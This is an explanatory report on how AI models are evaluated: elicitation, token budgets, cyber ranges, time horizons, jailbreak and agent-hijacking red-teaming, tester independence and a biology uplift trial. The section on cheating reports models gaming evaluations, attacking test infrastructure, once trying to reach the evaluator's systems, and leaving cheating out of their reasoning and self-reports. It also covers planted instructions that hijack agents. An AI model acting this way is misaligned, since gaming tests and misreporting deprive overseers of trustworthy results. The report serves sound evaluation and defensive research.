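If a model completes such a task honestly even once, it can do the task. A failure may be due to a confusing prompt, a broken tool, too small a budget or a refusal rather than inability. To prove that a model can't do something, a tester would have to rule out every better prompt, tool and budget, and there are too many to try.

Simulated environments often have faults. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which covers tests several governments ran together in 2025, reports that two models ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the cyber tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made the models' scores too low.

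In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, failed to complete Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that surrounds the equipment, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Weeks later, a newer checkpoint (a version saved at a different point in training) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial systems would soon have had to withdraw the claim, although the later result doesn't prove that the earlier checkpoint could have completed the simulation.

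### Elicitation, step by step

Since a weak set-up can hide an ability, testers put effort into bringing it out. They can improve six things:

1. Prompts. The tester asks the model to plan, divide the task into parts and check its work, and she rewrites instructions that it misreads.
2. Tools. She gives it a command line, a way to run Python programs or access to the internet.
3. Scaffold. She changes the loop itself, for example by having several copies of the model criticise each other's plans.
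4. Attempts. She lets the model try repeatedly and keeps the best result.
5. Computing budget. She lets each attempt run for longer.
6. Further training. She trains the model on similar tasks, or trains it not to refuse.

On SWE-bench, a software benchmark, the best outside scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The gap later narrowed, perhaps because scaffolds matter less for newer models or because the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

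UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* doesn't list further training among its techniques. Further training requires access to the model's parameters or help from its developer. The omission matters for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

The protocol is a checklist that UK AISI wrote in 2025 because its teams were doing elicitation inconsistently. Before the main experiment, the researcher chooses a baseline, plans the analysis and runs a pilot study. She tunes on one set of tasks and reports results on another. She also checks for gross failures, such as a model that never uses its tools properly, and works through prompting techniques that might help. Afterwards she uses a standard format to report what she tried, including the changes that did nothing, so that colleagues don't repeat them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language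 Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that evaluators should record the reason for each change and its effect on the score, so that others can judge whether the final set-up was a fair test.

UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. A lone amateur probably won't build a team of cooperating agents, but a well-funded group might. A score from a basic set-up may therefore be a fair estimate of what the amateur could achieve but a poor estimate of what the group could.

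### What larger budgets reveal

A tester can't use a checklist to determine when she has tried hard enough. But she can check whether the computing limit was high enough by raising it and seeing whether the score goes up.

In the 2025 joint exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model stopped early, and the other continued but made little progress. The exercise's organisers warned that more capable models might behave differently.

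UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, tested models released up to November 2025 with much larger token limits. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI published in March 2026, reported that recent models could make productive use of limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks could be solved with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker could easily afford it.

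Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI checked whether this holds outside cyber security. They ran six models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks and compared the usual budget with a much larger one.

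| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

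Extra computing helps a lot on some tasks and barely at all on others. On HealthBench, a more than 600-fold increase in computing barely improved the score, possibly because the model can't check medical advice by running it, as it can with code. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth about 8 points.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This differs from the table because the summary starts from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from the top of the range that published tests use. Readers who see only "25%" would form a very different idea of how much a tester misses from readers who see only "0.3 points".

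The scoring was also generous. The model could make up to 999 submissions per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This rule suits tests of hacking better than tests of medical advice. In half of the runs, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

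If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound. If it has flattened, the tester has better evidence of a limit, though only for that scaffold and those tools. Irregular also suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if two of ten $10 attempts succeed, the cost per success is $50. This figure is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, and at very large ones because money is spent continuing runs that will fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success gives a tester good value, and that lowest cost is also an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend.

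### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

UK AISI's best-known cyber range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over completely. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In its tests, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish at all. With a limit of 100 million tokens, it completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported 6 completions in 10 for the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (UK AISI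 had first reported 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* recorded.)

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which suits small samples.

| Model | Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 7–65% |
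| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 26–88% |

The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of its ten runs and the first in three, but ten runs each are too few to show that the newer one is twice as good. If the two were equally capable and chance alone decided which of the 20 runs produced the nine completions, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). UK AISI would need nearly 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

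The newer checkpoint is probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower. But how much better is unclear, partly because full completions exaggerate small differences. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, which they aren't, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs, and one that got each step right 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure, since a run that stops at step 31 counts for nearly as much as a complete one.

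For some purposes the uncertainty hardly matters. An attacker who could try ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once if the true success rate were 30%, and about a 50% chance even if it were 7%. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the danger exists than of how reliable the model is.

More runs would narrow the intervals only for this network, just as repeated attempts at a benchmark narrow them only for that benchmark's questions. In May 2026, UK AISI had only one other range, Cooling Tower.

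The first checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its result of 3 in 10 would probably be higher with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint had levelled off by that point, close to the top of the scale. The Last Ones is becoming too easy a test to measure further progress in that model.

### Two laboratories and one model

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 used the same range and limit. NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

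On completions alone, the gap between 1 and 7 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), but the gap between Kimi K3 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint easily could be (p ≈ 0.58). The difference is much clearer in the browser test, where the leading models reached the most serious stage, taking control of the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

The range also revealed a difference between two models that shorter tasks had missed. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, had performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Perhaps GLM-5.2 has the individual skills but is worse at combining them over many hours of work.

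The two government laboratories jointly reported one set of numbers. Without two sets to compare, we can't tell how far their results would have differed, so the assessment isn't quite a check on reproducibility. It does show that the laboratories could agree on a method and on what the results meant, which is useful when their governments may have to respond to the same model.

The assessment was also incomplete, because the way Kimi K3 was hosted meant the laboratories could run only some of their tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from the browser test alone, so the estimate has a wider confidence interval than those for other models, which drew on more tasks from more areas. The scale for these estimates is also easy to misread, because a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a model's success rate from 50% to about 91% on one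 task but only from 1% to 9% on another.

### Time horizons

Ranges are expensive to build, and a result such as "step 17 of 32" means little to anyone who hasn't seen the steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses human working time as a more general scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with a four-hour horizon may take only ten minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled human four hours.

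To calculate a horizon, the tester estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and runs the model on all of them. She then fits a curve such as this one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, a is higher for a more capable model, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when a = b × log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is shorter, at 2^((a − ln 4)/b). If the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

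This method works only if the model fails enough of the long tasks to show where its success rate falls. METR's set has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or longer. A model that completes nearly all five could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the test would provide almost no data to distinguish the two. METR therefore treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

UK AISI has the same problem with its cyber tasks. In May 2026 the longest task was 12 hours, only six took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. People have attempted little more than a third of the tasks under timed conditions, so most of the lengths are experts' guesses. UK AISI keeps time horizons measurable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens, which it says understates what they can do. With that limit, it estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every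 eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software results give 4.2 months, so the pace doesn't seem to depend on one laboratory's choices. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted.

The token limit affects the apparent pace of progress as well as the level. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers the results of the newest models most, because they could have solved those tasks with more tokens. When UK AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released in the previous year became about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

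That finding deserves some caution. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task in the suite as it stood in May, and the steeper trend depends partly on it. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size, because one slightly older model went from about 40 minutes to about four hours, well within the range of the tasks.

### Cheating

Success on a task proves an ability only if the model succeeded in the intended way. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. In these tests, that includes searching the internet for the solution and attacking the software that runs the test, but not hacking the target, which is the task itself.

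UK AISI had another language model read the records and flag possible cheating. It checked this monitor against cases that people had found and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. CyberScoop lists the five models tested as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. All five attempted to cheat unprompted at least some of the time. For GPT-5.4 the rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cheating. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less, which suggests that the details of training matter more than capability.

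One test was impossible to solve because UK AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept looking for a way round, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own systems, but failed. If it had succeeded, the automatic scoring could have counted the task as solved.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well, because the models often failed to mention it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only sometimes, because models often leave the cheating out of it. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

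How evaluators score cheating can matter more than anything else in a test. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. The range is so wide because there are few very long tasks, so a handful of scores on them moves the whole curve. Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible choice for measuring ability, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. None of the three figures is a sound basis for comparing Sol with another model.

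### Reading the transcripts

Testers find cheating, broken tools and refusals by reading transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. What they find can change a score. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 attempts. The tester reads the transcripts and finds that the model cheated in 6 of the passes, and that 12 of the 60 failures followed a fault in the environment and 5 were refusals.

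| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Count cheating as failure | 34 / 100 | 34% |
| Also leave out faults and refusals | 34 / 83 | 41% |
| Leave out all doubtful attempts | 34 / 77 | 44% |

The third figure is almost the same as the unreviewed score only because two errors happened to cancel. If faults mostly affect the hardest tasks, dropping the affected attempts makes the remaining set easier and the score too high. Rerunning them in a repaired environment is better when there is time.

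Reading transcripts of agents' work is slow. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a team went through 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and found refusals, faulty use of tools and types of failure that a pass rate doesn't show. Language models can do some of the reading, but in the 2025 joint exercise two models disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of judgements about whether agents had behaved safely, and were usually too lenient. In October 2026 UK AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps a person follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

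UK AISI says that people review the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated them. This is reassuring about cheating that reviewers would recognise, but nobody can give the same assurance about methods that reviewers haven't thought of. A short testing period also leaves less time to look for cheating.

### What the simulation leaves out

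Some features of a simulated test make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a real company, and others make it look less dangerous. This applies even when the model succeeded without cheating and reviewers checked the result carefully.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the estimate of real attacks |
|---|---|
| No defenders or defensive software | Too high |
| No penalty for setting off alarms | Too high |
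| No time pressure | Too high |
| Access to the network at the start | Too high |
| A planned route to the goal | Too high |
| Tidy systems | Usually too high |
| A limited token budget and a simple scaffold | Too low |
| No skilled person helping | Too low |

The absence of defenders is probably the largest of these. A model in The Last Ones can make conspicuous mistakes and try again until it runs out of tokens. In a defended company, a mistake could raise an alarm, and staff could remove the intruder within the hour. The calculation about an attacker who tries ten times also assumes that the first failure doesn't warn anyone.

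Every range has a planned route to a solution, so a model is right to keep looking for one, whereas a well-run company's network may have no open route. The effect of a range's tidiness is harder to judge. Real networks have old software, missing records and machines that nobody remembers installing, which could confuse a model that has practised on cleaner systems but could also give it weaknesses to exploit that no range designer thought of.

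Testers can't calculate the net effect of these biases. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but says it can't be sure whether the model can attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would let it measure some of what it now has to guess.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some sceptics think the danger is exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe could mean that the simulations are too easy and the model is less capable against real networks than its results suggest. But UK AISI runs such tests with the developers' cyber filters off, so it could also mean that the filters on the public version stopped the people who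 tried to misuse it, or that few people tried.

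## Evidence from deliberate attacks on safeguards

Testers have to attack a model's safeguards to find out how well those safeguards would stop somebody who wants to misuse the public version. A test of the model's hacking ability doesn't show this if the developer's filters are off. Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, means trying to make a model or system do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon or sending a customer's files to a stranger.

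A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however many other attempts failed. A search that finds nothing shows only that a particular team, with the access it had and perhaps two weeks to work, found no way through. The rule of three can't turn that result into a useful bound, because attackers look for failures rather than meeting them by chance. UK AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across a range of harmful requests) for every system the institute had tested. The developers had presumably attacked most of those systems themselves first, so a search that finds nothing has been a poor guide to whether a weakness exists.

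### The same model at 11% and 81%

How often attacks succeed in testing depends heavily on how well they suit the model. The clearest demonstration is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by CAISI, the US testing centre. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page, hoping that an AI agent working for somebody else will read and obey them.

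The centre used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and some material that contains a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the US and British centres then used a random subset of the user tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other settings they had not been designed for.

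Both measurements used the same model, which was much more resistant to the old attacks than its predecessor. A developer who reran a fixed list of attacks on each version would therefore have seen real progress but missed most of the remaining risk.

Borrowing attacks from other models doesn't solve this, because attacks taken from a weak model tend to make a strong one look safer than it is. CAISI later helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded against all 13. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

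### One attempt or a hundred

The simplest measure is the share of attempts that succeed. An attacker who can keep trying cares more about the chance of at least one success within k attempts. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The other two rates in the table are the lowest and highest for any model in a public attack competition in November 2026. They come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December.

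| Success per attempt | At least one success in 15 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 4% | 26% |
| 2% | 26% | 87% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 84% | over 99.9% |

Readers need to know which measure they are looking at, because the tracker uses more than one. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% on attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, which is the chance of a break within one attempt. On hijacking attacks, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and those are chances of a break within 15 attacks. The 1.4% and the 2.3% look alike, but 1.4% per attempt would become 19% over 15 independent attempts. (The tests also use different attacks, so they don't rank Astra against Argon in any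 case.)

The US centre's own data suggest that repeated attempts are not independent. Its attacks on five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose only to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times and counted any success. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded at least once. Both figures would fit a hypothetical attack that always works in half of the scenarios, works 23% of the time in another three tenths, and never works in the remaining fifth. Repetition helps only in the middle group, so the formula, which assumes independence, exaggerates what an attacker gains by repeating an attack.

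Attackers learn from each refusal, which can raise their chance of success as they go, and some are much better at it than others. In Gray Swan's November competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If every message had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke a model at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill surely explains some of the gap. The 2.8% is an average across this group and would poorly predict the success rate of either a casual attacker or a professional.

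An average success rate can also hide how much harm each attack would do. The five tasks in the hijacking study ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program on the user's computer. Running the program often worked and would have serious consequences, while stealing a large amount of data rarely worked but would do great damage.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a way to grade jailbreaks for cyberattacks individually instead of counting them. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, which measure how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against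 relying on the draft before then.

### Hours and dollars to a first success

Evaluators can also measure how much work the first successful attack takes. UK AISI timed its experts as they searched for a universal jailbreak that would extract help with biological misuse from each of two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took ten minutes to break the earlier system using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one with a new attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

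That is good evidence that the later system was harder to break, but the factor of 40 is uncertain because it comes from one search per system. If two systems were equally strong, and an expert had the same chance of breaking either in any given minute, luck alone would produce a gap of 40 times or more in about 5% of such pairs. The improvement was also uneven. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. General ability was also a weak predictor of robustness. Across the models in one public competition, scores on the science benchmark GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

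More recent figures come from FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, which measured the cost of the search in dollars. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five risk areas. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results from July:

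| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

For the last two models, the dollar figure is only a lower bound, and the true cost might be $15,000 or many times that. All the attacks combined techniques that were already public, so the zeros are weak evidence about what a team could do by inventing its own, as UK AISI's experts had to. The scoring rule would also exclude an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in an area, although an attacker might find it very useful. The evidence for a difference between the models is much stronger, because FAR.AI used the same procedure on all four, and on Grok and Gemini even the random search found dozens of universal jailbreaks.

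### Why one question is not enough

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests can miss how a model behaves over a conversation. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative. The whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people, even though each question may look harmless by itself.

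Anthropic therefore recommends testing whole conversations. A second AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model, which fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. That rule makes sense for information that does harm as soon as someone has it, but it also makes the score depend on the conversation's length. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones, so laboratories would have to agree on a length before comparing results. A clumsy simulated user would also make the tested model look safer than it is.

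In older tests of several open-weight models, Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that all of them were vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns. Success rates ranged from 25.86% for a small Google model to 92.78% for Mistral's Large-2, according to ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’*.

Anthropic also objects to relying on refusal rates, and wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it wouldn't give a person who needs help a sympathetic answer or direct them to human support. A model that refuses to discuss computer security can't help a company defend itself. Grading either kind of error can go wrong, since an AI judge may pass a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even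 if harmful information follows.

### What was switched on, and on which day

A red-teaming result applies only to the configuration tested. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is unusually informative about this because OpenAI supplied the same trained model with different safeguards. One variant had no biological safeguards. Another kept the model's own refusal training but had the separate filters, called classifiers, switched off. Others had all the safeguards that the public version would have.

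In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the full production variants refused every one of a set of requests for help in evading screening. An early variant with the classifiers off rarely refused, so that version depended on the classifiers for nearly all its protection against these requests. Testing only the production system would have missed this dependence, and anyone who later got past the classifiers would have met little resistance from the model itself. Evaluators would also have been misled if they had tested only the variant without classifiers, because they would have wrongly concluded that the public could get this help just by asking.

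After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. This is encouraging, but a perfect score on the questions that prompted the fix is weaker evidence than one on new questions. SecureBio received access on 26 October and the updated configurations on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the version without safeguards matters most. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. UK AISI says a developer can't patch weaknesses in a model it no longer hosts. Copies that people have already downloaded will stay the same while attackers keep finding new methods.

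Test results for hosted systems can go out of date when someone finds a new attack or the developer patches a weakness. A developer may also loosen a filter because it blocks too many legitimate users. SecureBio now regularly repeats BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that measures both refusals of hazardous questions and answers to harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models' scores stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A buyer who relied on the October figure would have been wrong within weeks. The Forum's proposed severity grades would also go out of date, since a jailbreak that adds something to the tools available in 2026 may add nothing to those available in 2028.

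### Testers who also work for developers

Gray Swan is a useful case for examining how independent an outside tester can be. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Bosnian-language article from May 2026, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the developers Gray Swan works for. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company has a commercial reason to please the developers it works for, but it also has one to make their models look vulnerable, because it sells software that blocks attacks on AI systems.

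Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with the tracker. It says that it funds the public evaluations itself, controls the findings and publishes every result, according to iAfrica and the tracker. The promise to publish every result is probably the most valuable, because a tester could otherwise mislead readers by leaving out embarrassing results, without falsifying any. Nvidia's Nemotron model did worst on the hijacking test even though Nvidia developed 12 new benchmarks with Gray Swan, which is some evidence against favouritism.

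OpenAI's models did well in several of the tests and had the lowest rate of cheating on ordinary tasks. That isn't evidence of bias, but readers who suspect it can't rerun the tests because Gray Swan keeps the questions private. The best available check is to compare the results with those of other testers. FAR.AI also found OpenAI's safeguards stronger than Google's, although it tested older models.

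Disclosure rules deal with some conflicts of interest better than others. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, wrote AEF-1, a set of conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but gaps in the rules can't establish that by themselves. His hardest point to answer is that a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even without payment or threats.

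NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise describes a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and developers and a lack of uniform rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits with deep, secure access to a developer's confidential information, at four levels of assurance. Such access would let auditors check much more than a model's replies, but a developer that could withdraw it at will would still have the same power over them. SecureBio did publish an unwelcome finding about Astra, after OpenAI had fixed the problem. Outsiders cannot count the findings that testers softened or left out.

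## Evidence from controlled trials with people

A model's score on a question set such as DualChem doesn't show its uplift, which is the evaluators' term for how much the model adds to what a person could have done without it. Someone who gets past the model's safeguards and obtains laboratory instructions may still contaminate the cells, choose the wrong reagent or fail to notice that the model has made a mistake. They might also have found equally good instructions on YouTube. Measuring uplift directly therefore requires observing people as they carry out the work.

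Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. The same model might help a biology student a lot but hardly help a professional virologist, who already knows the information it would provide. It might not help a complete beginner either, if he can't tell its good advice from its bad.

### Letting chance decide who gets the model

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which participants get the model. The groups with and without it then differ in skill and motivation only by luck, and the tester can calculate how large a difference luck alone would produce. If she simply gave the model to 100 people and counted how many finished a task, she wouldn't know how many would have finished without it. Comparing them with people who chose not to use AI wouldn't help much, because the two groups may differ in skill or motivation.

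The meaning of a trial's result depends on what the comparison group can use. If its members have only the internet, the trial measures how much AI helps people beyond what the internet provides. If they have last year's model, it measures how much the new model adds to the help people can already get, which is probably more relevant to a developer's decision about a release.

The tester also chooses a primary endpoint, the one outcome on which she will judge the trial, and registers it before she sees any results. Otherwise, she could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report only the best one. Even if the model had no effect on any of them, she would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the 5% level.

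### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. It describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 of them were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines.

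The tasks used materials that don't cause disease to imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several rounds of growth, assembling two pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks.

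Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed their samples didn't. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together. After the trial, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original figure because they had supplied too little DNA for the original to be realistic. They hadn't yet seen who belonged to which group, so they couldn't have chosen a pass mark that favoured one of them.

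| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

On the primary endpoint, the AI group did slightly worse, by an amount that chance easily explains. The significant result in the last row needs some caution. It excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed sessions, and removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The two groups lost almost the same number, so the resulting bias is probably small. Cell culture was also one of several secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

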